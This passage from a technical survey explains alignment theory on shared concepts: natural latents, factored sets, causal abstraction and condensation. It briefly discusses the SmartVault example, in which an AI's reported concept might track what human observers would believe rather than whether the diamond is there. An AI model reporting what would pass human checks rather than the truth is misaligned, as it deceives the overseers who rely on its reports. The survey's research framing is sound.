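| | Flat 2: rain, kettle on | Flat 2: rain, kettle off | Flat 2: dry, kettle on | Flat 2: dry, kettle off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 1: rain, kettle on | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
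| Flat 1: rain, kettle off | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat 1: dry, kettle on | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Flat 1: dry, kettle off | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The two reports share one bit, whether it is raining, and each has its own bit of noise. Rain is an exact natural latent because it satisfies both redundancy and mediation. It satisfies redundancy because either report alone reveals whether it is raining, and mediation because, once that is known, the noise in one report provides no information about the noise in the other.

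Bob may organize his model very differently. His latent might be the whole of the first report, or both the rain and the price of umbrellas, and either would determine whether it is raining. He could not use only the fact that exactly one of "rain" and "kettle 1 on" is true. That fact fails mediation, because someone who knew only that could still use the first report to predict the second.

An exact natural latent exists when some feature of $X_1$ always equals some feature of $X_2$ and the observations are otherwise unrelated. In the table, the shared feature is the label of the block, and that label is the latent.

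### Two bits that usually agree

Now suppose that each observation is a single fair bit and that the two bits agree 90 per cent of the time:

| | $X_2=0$ | $X_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1=0$ | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| $X_1=1$ | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Someone who knows one bit has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty left about the other, so the two share about 0.53 bits of information. Yet they have no exact natural latent, because none of the cells is zero. Redundancy requires $f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ in every possible case. The top left cell gives $f_1(0)=f_2(0)$, and the bottom left cell gives $f_1(1)=f_2(0)$. So $f_1(0)=f_1(1)$, and the latent has to be a constant. But the bits are still correlated given a constant, so it fails mediation.

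The bits might, for instance, be the readings of two cheap sensors on one door. If each sensor is right about 94.7 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they agree 90 per cent of the time. Then there are at least three candidates for the latent, with these errors in bits:

| Latent | Mediation error | Uncertainty left by $X_1$ | Uncertainty left by $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
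| A copy of $X_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Whether the door is really open | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The state of the door causes the readings to agree, but it isn't a natural latent, because neither reading alone is accurate enough to determine it. If Alice uses a copy of $X_1$ as her concept and Bob uses a copy of $X_2$, each will mistranslate the other one time in ten.

More evidence in each observation would change this. If each observation consisted of five readings with independent errors, a majority vote would be wrong about once in 700 cases, and either observation alone would leave less than 0.02 bits of uncertainty about the door. Wentworth and Lorell also recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 rather than 1,000 separate observations, because their error bound gets worse as the number of observations grows.

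### Finding a concept that must be there

The theorem is most relevant to unknown representation, Yudkowsky's case in which a programmer knows what diamond is but cannot find it in the agent's model. Yudkowsky had only hoped that a good model would contain diamond as a category. Under the theorem, if an agent reorganizes its knowledge without changing its predictions, the old concept of diamond can be computed from the new variables, provided that "diamond" was a natural latent over two things the agent predicts and the reorganized model still explains how those things are related.

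The function may be useless in practice, though. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) had already objected in *Natural Abstractions* that Wentworth's results concern only how much information a variable contains, not how the variable represents it. Their example is a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's model stores the temperature in scrambled form, it contains as much information as Alice's, but she cannot decode it in practice. Wentworth agreed in 2023. The 2025 theorem does not resolve the objection, because it too is a statement about information.

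Redundancy also limits which concepts the theorem can identify. An exact natural latent is a function of $X_1$, which both models predict. An agent could therefore keep a goal about the latent by defining the goal as $f_1(X_1)$, without referring to any model's latents, just as de Blanc's agent could have kept its goal by aiming for the reading "right end". The theorem adds that Bob's internal variables must determine the same quantity. That might matter to the thermostat's owner if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are thermometers at opposite ends of the room. Putting the first thermometer in a cup of warm water changes $f_1(X_1)$ but not the variable in the model that explains why the two usually agree. But the two readings then no longer match, so redundancy fails and the theorem no longer identifies that variable.

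A perfect copy of the diamond in the SmartVault is a harder case. If the two observations come from the camera and a scale, neither one determines whether the diamond or the copy is on the pedestal, because both objects look and weigh the same. The two observations share at most the information that something looks and weighs like a diamond, which is close to what the human simulator reports. For the diamond itself to be a natural latent, Alice and Bob would have to agree about observations that distinguish it from the copy, and the people guarding the vault had no such observations.

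### Models that predict different things

Ontological crises usually begin because the new model predicts better than the old one, so some of their predictions differ. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by not requiring $X_1$ and $X_2$ to include everything Alice and Bob observe, so the two agents may disagree about the rest.

This is enough to recover the easy answer for de Blanc's corridors, that the right end of one corresponds to the right end of the other. Suppose the agent starts at either end with equal probability, looks, pushes against the wall next to it, and looks again. The four-square and five-square models both predict two identical readings, so "at the right end" is an exact natural latent and carries over.

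The third of the four squares doesn't. In the old model, an agent must be on that square if it has taken two steps right from the left end, or if it is on an inner square and its next step right will produce the reading "right end". Past and future readings each determine the square, as redundancy requires. But the new model predicts that after those two steps, a third will produce the reading "neither". The models disagree on the observations that would make the third square a shared concept, so the theorem gives no more help than $\phi$ did in choosing between the socket and the door.

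Wentworth and Lorell make a similarly limited claim about scientific theories. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory explains all the interactions between those parts, concepts that are natural latents over those parts will survive. They suggest that scientists could use this result to check whether their concepts are likely to outlast the current theory. For example, Newton's and Einstein's theories make nearly the same predictions about parcels in a warehouse, but not about the orbit of Mercury.

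The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but even for parcels it assumes that the two models' predictions agree exactly. Wentworth and Lorell had pointed out this potential weakness a year earlier in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. For example, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be random strings of a million bits. Alice thinks they are independent. Bob agrees, except that he allows a one-in-a-million chance that the second string is a copy of the first. If Alice is right, Bob's predictions are worse than hers by only about a millionth of a bit. In Alice's model, a constant is a perfect natural latent because the strings share no information. In Bob's model, the strings share about one bit on average (a million bits with probability one in a million), so the constant fails mediation by about one bit. With longer strings, this error can be arbitrarily large.

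*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* offers a partial remedy. Suppose an agent is unsure which of several distributions is correct and averages them. If a latent is approximately natural over the average, and stays so when the agent changes the weights, it is approximately natural over each distribution. A scientist undecided between two theories could test her concepts this way before choosing one. However, the latent must be defined in both theories, and the thermostat agent has only a list of atoms that do not appear in its new theory.

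### Latents that contain extra noise

Some useful concepts fail redundancy for a less interesting reason. The temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether the person in it has goose pimples. Someone who has seen the mirror may learn almost nothing more about the temperature from her skin, but she still doesn't know it to the degree. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a stochastic natural latent. It satisfies mediation and a weaker form of redundancy, in which either observation contains everything that the pair reveals about the latent:

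$$I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)=0,\qquad I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)=0.$$

This also gives a weaker guarantee. The argument in *Minimal motivation of natural latents* then implies that Bob's latent determines only a probability distribution over the values of Alice's latent.

If these conditions hold exactly, a deterministic natural latent always exists too, because the observations must divide into blocks like those in the table of rain and kettles. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that something similar is true when the conditions hold approximately. In the bathroom example, the deterministic latent would be roughly whether it is warm enough to fog the mirror. The conjecture would be useful if true, because a stochastic latent is easier to look for in data. The search is for three variables, any one of which mediates between the other two.

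In April 2025 they offered a prize for a proof, and in August they published their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, hoping to improve its bound, worked through the proof for about 20 hours before finding a step that fails. They then looked for a counterexample to the conjecture itself. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they report that for pairs of bits, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one.

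They also tried to prove the conjecture from some very simple latents. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood shows that a constant or a copy of one observation always achieves a total error of at most

$$\min\big[I(X_1;X_2),\;H(X_1\mid X_2),\;H(X_2\mid X_1)\big].$$

For the bits that agree 90 per cent of the time, this is 0.47, and no deterministic latent has a lower error. But a commenter pointed out that the bound can be far too high, using an example like the two flats. For the flats, a constant and a copy each have an error of one bit, whereas the rain has none.

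Lorell settled the conjecture in August 2026. He had spent about a month getting language models to write a proof for the proof checker Lean. As *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* reports, for any two observations with finitely many values there is a deterministic latent that satisfies

$$\text{deterministic errors}\;\le\;C\times\text{stochastic errors}$$

for every stochastic latent, where each side adds up the mediation error and both redundancy errors. Lorell's proof gave $C=1771$. If a stochastic latent had errors of 0.01 bits, that would allow a deterministic one to have errors of nearly 18 bits, far more than most concepts contain. Others soon brought $C$ below 7, which reduces the 18 bits to 0.07. They also found a distribution for which $C$ has to be more than 2, so the ratio of 1.82 for pairs of bits is not the worst possible.

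A stronger version of the theorem, which would keep the mediation error fixed and bound only the redundancy errors, is false. The bits that agree 90 per cent of the time provide a counterexample. Let the latent be a copy of $X_1$ one per cent of the time and blank otherwise. Its mediation error is 0.526, slightly less than a constant's 0.531, and its redundancy error is 0.005. A deterministic latent that mediates as well cannot be constant, and every non-constant deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.47, about a hundred times as much.

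One of the people who improved the result doubted that it was especially important for the theory of natural abstractions. That doubt also seems right for the earlier problems. The result gives researchers more freedom in how they look for a shared concept, but both models must still make the same predictions.

### Do different minds learn the same concepts?

Chan and colleagues wrote their critique when Wentworth's main result was the telephone theorem. The theorem describes a message passing along an endless chain of variables, with noise at every link. The only information that survives in the long run is information that the links eventually pass on perfectly. Chan and colleagues objected that useful concepts don't survive forever. The speed of a spinning gear, for example, matters to someone standing next to it but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this objection too,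 and the 2025 theorem meets it by using just two observations and a finite error.

It does not answer their objection about the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are either both to the left of some point or both to the right. Each particle's position reveals which side they are on, so the side is redundant information. But physicists often describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then only the centre of mass reveals the side. Wentworth replied that physics is local, which favours dividing the world into patches of space. Jenner was not convinced, because the centre of mass seemed to him a reasonable variable. In the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide what they observe into $X_1$ and $X_2$. Two people looking at the same room can probably do this, but it is less obvious that a person and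 an AI with very different sensors can.

The theorem also doesn't divide a latent into separate concepts. Any small patch of a gear gives an estimate of both the gear's speed and its temperature, so the natural latent contains the two together. The sum and difference of the two numbers contain the same information. Chan and colleagues noted that nothing in the mathematics picks out speed and temperature as the natural concepts, although the hypothesis implies that minds will use those rather than arbitrary mixtures of them. The thermostat agent would know that its new model contains the combined latent, but not which part of it to hold at 20. Condensation, a related theory, does divide latents into smaller pieces.

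The largest gap is the lack of a theorem showing that training or evolution leads minds to shared abstractions. Chan and colleagues found none, and Wentworth and Lorell do not supply one. They offer an intuitive argument instead. By their theorem, any latent that satisfies mediation contains at least as much information as the natural latent. A mind that has to pass predictions through a narrow channel should therefore tend to use the natural latent, because it is the smallest that works. The argument is plausible, but one reader of the critique pointed out that the data and computing power needed to learn an abstraction also matter, and the theory leaves them out.

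The evidence that different models share concepts is mixed. Wentworth and Lorell argue that babies must already have picked out most of the things a word could mean, because they learn words from a handful of examples. They also note that neural networks contain many concepts that people recognize, and that engineers can sometimes merge two networks. But Chan and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which networks learned different representations of the same mathematical task, even when they had the same architecture and saw the same data in the same order.

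How much such cases should count against the hypothesis is unclear. One commenter complained that a defender can answer every counterexample by saying that the hypothesis covers only most minds. In the debate over *Abstractions are not Natural*, a later critique, a sceptic asked what would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if systems that fail to converge are not. The theorem is easier to judge than the hypothesis because its assumptions are precise enough to check for a particular system.

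Recent experiments suggest that trained systems may not satisfy those assumptions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three kinds of AI agent that learn a world-model, on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Let $r(s)$ be the model's internal representation of the true state $s$. If the environment moves from $s$ to $f(s,a)$ after action $a$, a faithful model should predict the representation of the new state:

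$$\hat f\big(r(s),a\big)=r\big(f(s,a)\big).$$

De Blanc used nearly the same requirement to score his map $\phi$. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider had each model predict its future representations for a given series of actions, and compared these predictions with the representations it formed from the actual observations. They also required $r$ to preserve the full state, and checked this by training a separate network to read the state from the representation.

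None of the models was faithful. Two kinds of agent earned high rewards even though their predictions were poor after a few steps. When the agents learned from images, the predictions of all three kinds of model stopped matching the pole's motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. The positions of objects were mostly easy to read from the representations, with errors up to 7 per cent as large as those of a probe trained on shuffled data. Velocities were harder to read, with errors of 3 to 22 per cent.

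This shows that an agent can succeed at a task without a model that predicts the world well. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that some of the missing information may be in the parts of the agent that choose its actions. If so, someone who searched only the world-model for a human concept could miss it. The study did not test natural latents, however, and more capable models might do better.

### Whether values have to be natural

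An AI might share every natural latent with people without sharing their values. Chan and colleagues distinguish two ways natural abstractions could help with alignment. In an especially fortunate world, human values would themselves be natural abstractions that most AI systems learn, and even crude alignment methods might work. Otherwise, AI systems might still learn many of the concepts people use to express their values. Wentworth's hypothesis requires only the second, since he describes natural concepts as the inputs to human values.

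The theorem shows why this is enough for translation. If $\Lambda_A=g(\Lambda_B)$, then any utility function on Alice's latent is also a function of Bob's:

$$u(\Lambda_A)=u\big(g(\Lambda_B)\big).$$

The function $u$ doesn't have to be natural. Nothing about the air in a room makes 20 °C better than 15 °C, so an AI has to learn from the owner which temperature she prefers. But if temperature is a natural latent, even an idiosyncratic preference about it has a meaning in the AI's model.

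Some things people value fail the test even as inputs. A widow may want to keep the ring she was married in, not a perfect replica. If someone has secretly swapped the two, nothing she can observe about the ring today will reveal it, so redundancy fails. In Wentworth's 2020 example, a person hopes that a vanished friend has had a happy life. The friend's happiness also fails the test, because the person cannot observe it and an exact natural latent can always be determined from the observations. A detailed enough model might still contain the ring's history or the friend's life, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

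## 2021–2026: other formal theories of concepts and levels

When Yudkowsky suggested multi-level maps for the diamond maximizer, he remarked that nobody had proposed a formalism for probabilistic reasoning with them. Natural latents don't provide one, because they relate the concepts of two models and don't explain how a single model could represent both wings and atoms. Garrabrant came closer in 2021, although he started from a puzzle in decision theory.

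### A loop in decision theory

A chess player chooses her move by predicting the outcome, and the move then leads to the outcome. If a diagram of these causes uses a single variable for both the predicted and the actual outcome, its arrows form a loop. Judea Pearl's theory of causality, which represents causes as arrows between variables, doesn't allow loops.

Garrabrant told Filan, in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, that such loops seemed to appear throughout decision theory. He became more hopeful when he noticed that many of them came from confusing a variable with an abstract copy of it. For example, the prediction "I win a rook" is a coarse version of the outcome that leaves out nearly everything about the rest of the game. If the coarse version is settled first and the details later, there is no loop.

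A coarse copy is a function of the detailed original, and Pearl's methods for inferring causes from data work badly when some variables are functions of others. Garrabrant therefore wanted a theory of time that could handle abstraction. Filan objected that predictions are sometimes wrong, so they are not functions of what happens. Garrabrant agreed, but pointed out that two calculators can also disagree in principle, yet a high-level model may still treat their answers as the same.

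### Blue, green and grue

Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, starts from a finite set of possible worlds without any variables. In one of his examples, a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, which makes four worlds. A variable is a way of sorting these worlds into groups, such as by number, by colour, or by whether the symbol is "grue", a word adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman that here means "a green 0 or a blue 1".

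| Number | Colour | Is it grue? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | blue | no |
| 0 | green | yes |
| 1 | blue | yes |
| 1 | green | no |

A factorization is a set of questions for which every combination of answers picks out exactly one world. Number and colour form a factorization, but so do number and grue, and colour and grue. The only other factorization of four worlds is the single question "which world is it?"

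The questions in a factorization are called factors, and they work like independent sources of randomness. The history of any question is the smallest set of factors that determines its answer. Two questions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common, and one comes before another if its history is a proper part of the other's. If number and colour are the factors, then

$$h(\text{number})=\{\text{number}\},\qquad h(\text{grue})=\{\text{number},\text{colour}\},$$

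so the number comes before grue. If number and grue were the factors, grue would come before colour.

Data can show which factorization is right. Garrabrant proves that two questions are orthogonal if and only if they are statistically independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. Suppose that 30 per cent of the symbols are 1s and, independently, 20 per cent are green. Then 20 per cent of the 0s and 80 per cent of the 1s are grue, so number and grue are not independent and cannot both be factors. Colour and grue cannot both be factors either, because 30 per cent of the blue symbols and 70 per cent of the green ones are grue, which leaves number and colour as the only possible pair.

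This conclusion would hold even if there were many more worlds than the four anyone can tell apart. Grue and colour together determine the number, so the number's history lies within their combined histories. The number's history shares nothing with the history of colour, so it lies entirely within the history of grue.

The test can fail by coincidence. If 0 and 1 were equally common, grue would be independent of colour. Garrabrant's theory assumes that such coincidences don't happen, which he admits is awkward because people often give things a probability of exactly one half.

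This partly answers Chan and colleagues' objection about the gear's speed and temperature. If speed and temperature vary independently, their sum and difference usually don't, so speed and temperature are the better factors. But friction heats a fast gear, so in practice the two may not be independent.

It helps less with finding what a goal refers to, because the things people value are rarely factors. Temperature, for example, depends on every molecule in the room. A designer would still have to find the right way to sort possible worlds into groups. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 worlds, and the number of ways to group them has well over a thousand digits.

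### When an agent may hold a fact fixed

Garrabrant also used factored sets to define what it means for an agent to observe something. Suppose an agent has to decide what to do if it rains. It counts as observing the rain if its choice is orthogonal to whether it rains and, if it doesn't rain, orthogonal to everything the agent cares about. The agent can then safely choose as if rain were certain.

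Each condition fails in a well-known puzzle. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the agent to do on seeing the contents. The agent can see the money and still not observe it in Garrabrant's sense, because its choice affects whether the money is there. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for payment on tails. On heads, it gives the agent a prize only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The choice to pay does not affect the coin, but it affects whether the agent gets the prize on heads, so the agent does not observe tails.

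The difficulty in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy was deciding which facts to hold fixed. Garrabrant's definition determines these facts once somebody has supplied a factored set, but that set already specifies what depends on the agent's choice. Someone who leaves the copy out of what depends on that choice will still get the wrong answer.

### Two models and a map between them

Researchers outside alignment, among them Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, took a different approach to levels called causal abstraction. They start with two causal models, one detailed and one abstract, and a map $\tau$ from the variables of the first to those of the second. A second map, $\omega$, matches interventions, which set variables to chosen values. The abstraction is valid if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening:

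$$\tau\big(\text{result of } i \text{ in the detailed model}\big)=\text{result of }\omega(i)\text{ in the abstract model}.$$

Suppose two heaters with outputs of $a$ and $b$ kilowatts warm a room to $10+5(a+b)$ °C. The abstract model has one variable for total heat. This abstraction is valid because a total of 2 warms the room to 20 °C whether one heater runs at 2 or both run at 1. If the second heater is moved beside an open window, where half its heat escapes, the temperature becomes $10+5a+2.5b$. Running only the first heater at 2 then gives 20 °C and running only the second at 2 gives 15 °C, so setting the total heat to 2 no longer has a definite effect.

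If people had always set both heaters alike, total heat would still have predicted the temperature perfectly. So a summary can contain all the information needed for prediction and still be useless for control. Wentworth had asked in 2019 for counterfactuals on a map to correspond to counterfactuals in the territory, and causal abstraction formalizes that requirement. But it takes the interventions in the detailed model as given, so it does not determine whether to vary one run of a copied program or both.

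Atticus Geiger and colleagues have applied causal abstraction to neural networks. For example, a researcher may suspect that a network adds three numbers by first adding two of them. She runs it on 4, 5 and 6 and copies the activations that she thinks hold the first sum, 9. Then she runs it on 1, 2 and 3 and overwrites the same activations with the copy. If she is right, the network outputs 12 (9 + 3) instead of 6.

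This amounts to an experimental search for $g$, the translation in the pointers problem. It works only if the researcher can write down the abstract model and predict the right answer for each intervention. The map also has to be reasonably simple, because an elaborate one could match a network to a calculation it doesn't perform, just as the codebook matched the motion of a rock's molecules to a spreadsheet. In the example of the diamond in the vault, a variable for whether an observer would believe the diamond is there might pass every test that people could check.

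### Molecules and temperature in one model

In *Factored space models* (2024), Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues argue that causal abstraction needs separate models because variables from different levels don't fit into one causal graph. For example, the variables could be the speeds of two molecules (each slow or fast), the temperature (the number of fast molecules), and a thermometer reading (the temperature plus a random error).

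The molecules provide no further information about the reading once the temperature is known, and the temperature provides none once both molecules are known, since they determine it. Under the rules for inferring independence from a causal graph, these two facts would imply that the reading is independent of both the molecules and the temperature. That is false, so no causal graph of these variables can show exactly the right independences.

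A factored space model, which is a restatement of finite factored sets, can. The factors are the two molecules' speeds and the thermometer's error:

| Variable | History | History once the temperature is known to be 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The molecules | left speed, right speed | left speed, right speed |
| The temperature | left speed, right speed | none |
| The reading | left speed, right speed, error | error |

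The temperature comes before the reading because the temperature's history is a proper subset of the reading's. In the last column, the histories of the molecules and the reading share no factor, so the two are independent given the temperature. Conditioning can also make factors dependent on each other. Given that exactly one molecule is fast, learning that it is the left one reveals that the right one is slow, so both speeds stay in the molecules' history. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that comparing histories in this way always gives the right answer about independence in a finite model, apart from numerical coincidences.

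This answers part of Yudkowsky's request, since one probability distribution covers both levels, with a rule for what depends on what. But he had wanted an agent that represents an adder and fills in the logic gates only where necessary. In a factored space, the detailed level defines everything else, so the agent must start with all the gates. Demski and Garrabrant had also said that the levels in a real agent's beliefs sometimes contradict each other. In a factored space they can't, because the temperature is by definition a function of the molecules. A thermostat agent that had just adopted quantum physics would need someone to supply the corresponding function of quantum states.

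### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat, who worked with Garrabrant on factored sets, published a theory of concepts called condensation in 2025. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with the example of an information desk. Each visitor brings one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk answers them from notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The only goal is to minimize the amount of text fetched.

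Ordinary data compression would put everything into one short notebook, which the clerk would have to fetch for every question. At the other extreme, each question could have its own notebook. But if fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, a visitor who asks about both would get that material twice. It is better to put the differential equations in a third notebook, tagged for both subjects.

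In a smaller example, a fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Three words are then chosen independently, each "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The visitor may ask for any of the words. The costs in bits are:

| Question | Least possible | One compressed notebook | A notebook for each word | A topic notebook and a short one for each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
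| The first word | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The first two words | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Only the last scheme is as efficient as possible for every question, and it is the only one with a separate notebook for the topic.

In the probabilistic version of the theory, the answers are random variables $X_i$ and the notebooks are latent variables. Let $Y_A$ be the latent tagged with the set of questions $A$. The cost of a set of questions $B$ is

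$$\sum_{A\,\cap\, B\neq\varnothing}H\big(Y_A\mid Y_{A'}\text{ for all larger sets }A'\supset A\big)\;\ge\;H(X_B).$$

The clerk always fetches the more general notebooks too, so each notebook counts only for what it adds to them. For example, a reader of the notebook on fluid mechanics also has the one on differential equations. A scheme is a perfect condensation if the two sides are equal for every $B$.

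Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations of the same variables correspond. The correspondence is between notebooks taken together with all the more general ones above them. Suppose Alice's notebook for the first word distinguishes "cat or hammer" from "dog or saw", while Bob's distinguishes "cat or saw" from "dog or hammer". Neither notebook determines the other, but either one, combined with the topic, determines the word. The topic notebook has nothing above it, so Alice's and Bob's topic notebooks must match exactly. If the condensations are only approximately perfect, the correspondence is also approximate.

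Condensation therefore gives no reason to prefer Alice's way of dividing the words to Bob's, though Bob's looks rather like grue. Factored sets would sometimes give one. If 70 per cent of animal words were "cat" and 70 per cent of tool words were "hammer", Alice's distinction, unlike Bob's, would be independent of the topic.

### Compared with natural latents

The topic is also an exact natural latent, because any one of the words reveals it and the words are independent once it is known. This follows from the cost rule. If the notebooks needed for the first word contain no more information than the word itself, the word must determine everything in them.

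Wentworth and Lorell require Alice's concept to pass two tests and Bob's only one, so Alice can be confident in her concept without knowing much about how Bob thinks. Eisenstat's theorem requires both of them to have organized their information well, but it covers a whole system of concepts. Suppose, for example, that the first two words are either both in capitals or both in lower case, chosen at random, while the third is always in lower case. No exact natural latent then exists for all three words, because the topic doesn't account for the match between the first two, and their capitalization can't be inferred from the third. A condensation can record the capitalization by adding a notebook tagged for the first two words.

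Both theories assume that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the variables they start from. In condensation, these variables represent questions of interest, which need not be direct observations. The theory could therefore apply to a human and a machine with different sensors, but they would still have to share the questions. An agent in an ontological crisis may no longer be able to state its old questions. The choice of questions also determines how finely concepts are divided. If every question concerns a patch of a gear, the gear's speed and temperature have the same tags and go in the same notebook.

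Perfect condensation is often impossible. For example, suppose a visitor can ask for the results of two fair coin tosses and whether they match. Any two of these three answers determine the third, so two bits are enough for all of them. But no two answers share any information that could go in a common notebook. If each answer has its own notebook, a visitor who asks all three questions must read three bits, and any scheme that avoids the extra bit makes the visitor read more than necessary for some shorter request.

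Demski adds that the theory penalizes fetching information but not thinking about it, so a clerk may need a million years to work out an answer from a short notebook. He also finds the rules of the desk hard to justify except by their results. If the clerk could decide which notebooks to fetch after hearing the complete request, the best scheme would be to store a separate compressed answer for each possible request, with no shared concepts. He suggests penalizing storage as well, which would discourage such duplication.

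### Concepts that take many observations to learn

A perfect condensation requires every observation to completely reveal each latent it depends on, which few real observations do. *Research directions in condensation*, a 2026 survey of open problems, describes a weaker condition called almost perfect condensation, in which a latent may be recoverable only from many observations. In its example, each die in a collection has an unknown bias, and each observation is the sum of rolling two of the dice. A single sum gives little information about either die's bias, but enough sums reveal all the biases.

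The latents of two almost perfect condensations match one to one if they are well separated, meaning that no two latents concern nearly the same observations. Otherwise, a small group of latents in one condensation determines each latent in the other. Trees and their branches may be an example of the second case. One should be able to recover a tree's shape without seeing a particular branch, but the branch's shape only by looking near it. If the branch is nearly as big as the tree, these requirements conflict.

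The survey's simplest example is a walker who steps left or right at random. Alice might summarize a thousand steps by the walker's position at step 500 and then at points between, while Bob starts with the position at step 480. Twenty steps typically move the walker four or five places, so Bob's first number gives only a rough estimate of Alice's, but a few of his other positions make the estimate more precise. If human and machine concepts are related in this way, a good translation $g$ may exist even though no single variable in the machine corresponds to "tree".

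### MIRI's researchers and the turn to concepts

Garrabrant was at MIRI when he published finite factored sets, and he listed embedded agency among their applications. In the interview he called a framework that works well with abstraction "a major bottleneck for embedded agency". Wentworth had argued that researchers should study abstraction before decision theory, whereas Garrabrant came to abstraction because he kept running into it during years of work on agents that model themselves and each other.

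He was less sure how to describe the part about concepts like blue and grue. He first called it "a side effect" of the work on embedded agency, then partly took this back, because he works so abstractly in the hope of stumbling on results that are useful elsewhere. One possible use was interpreting neural networks, where individual neurons might be like grue, a scrambled version of variables that would make the network easier to understand.

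*Factored space models* has six authors, four of whom, including Garrabrant and Eisenstat, gave MIRI as an affiliation, although the paper appeared about six months after MIRI had parted with its Agent Foundations team. It doesn't cite *Embedded Agency* and presents itself mainly as a contribution to the theory of causality. It returns to the old concerns briefly at the end, suggesting that the theory might help with self-referencing systems and with agents whose actions depend on their models of the consequences.

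Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, introduces condensation by comparing it with Wentworth's research and with information theory. He proposes using it in interpretability, for example to condense a network's activations into clearer features or to design networks that store information this way from the start. He reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world, and would rather explain how agents can come to share concepts without one. Demski points out that Eisenstat's own theorem doesn't reflect this preference, since a perfect condensation, if one exists, is essentially unique.
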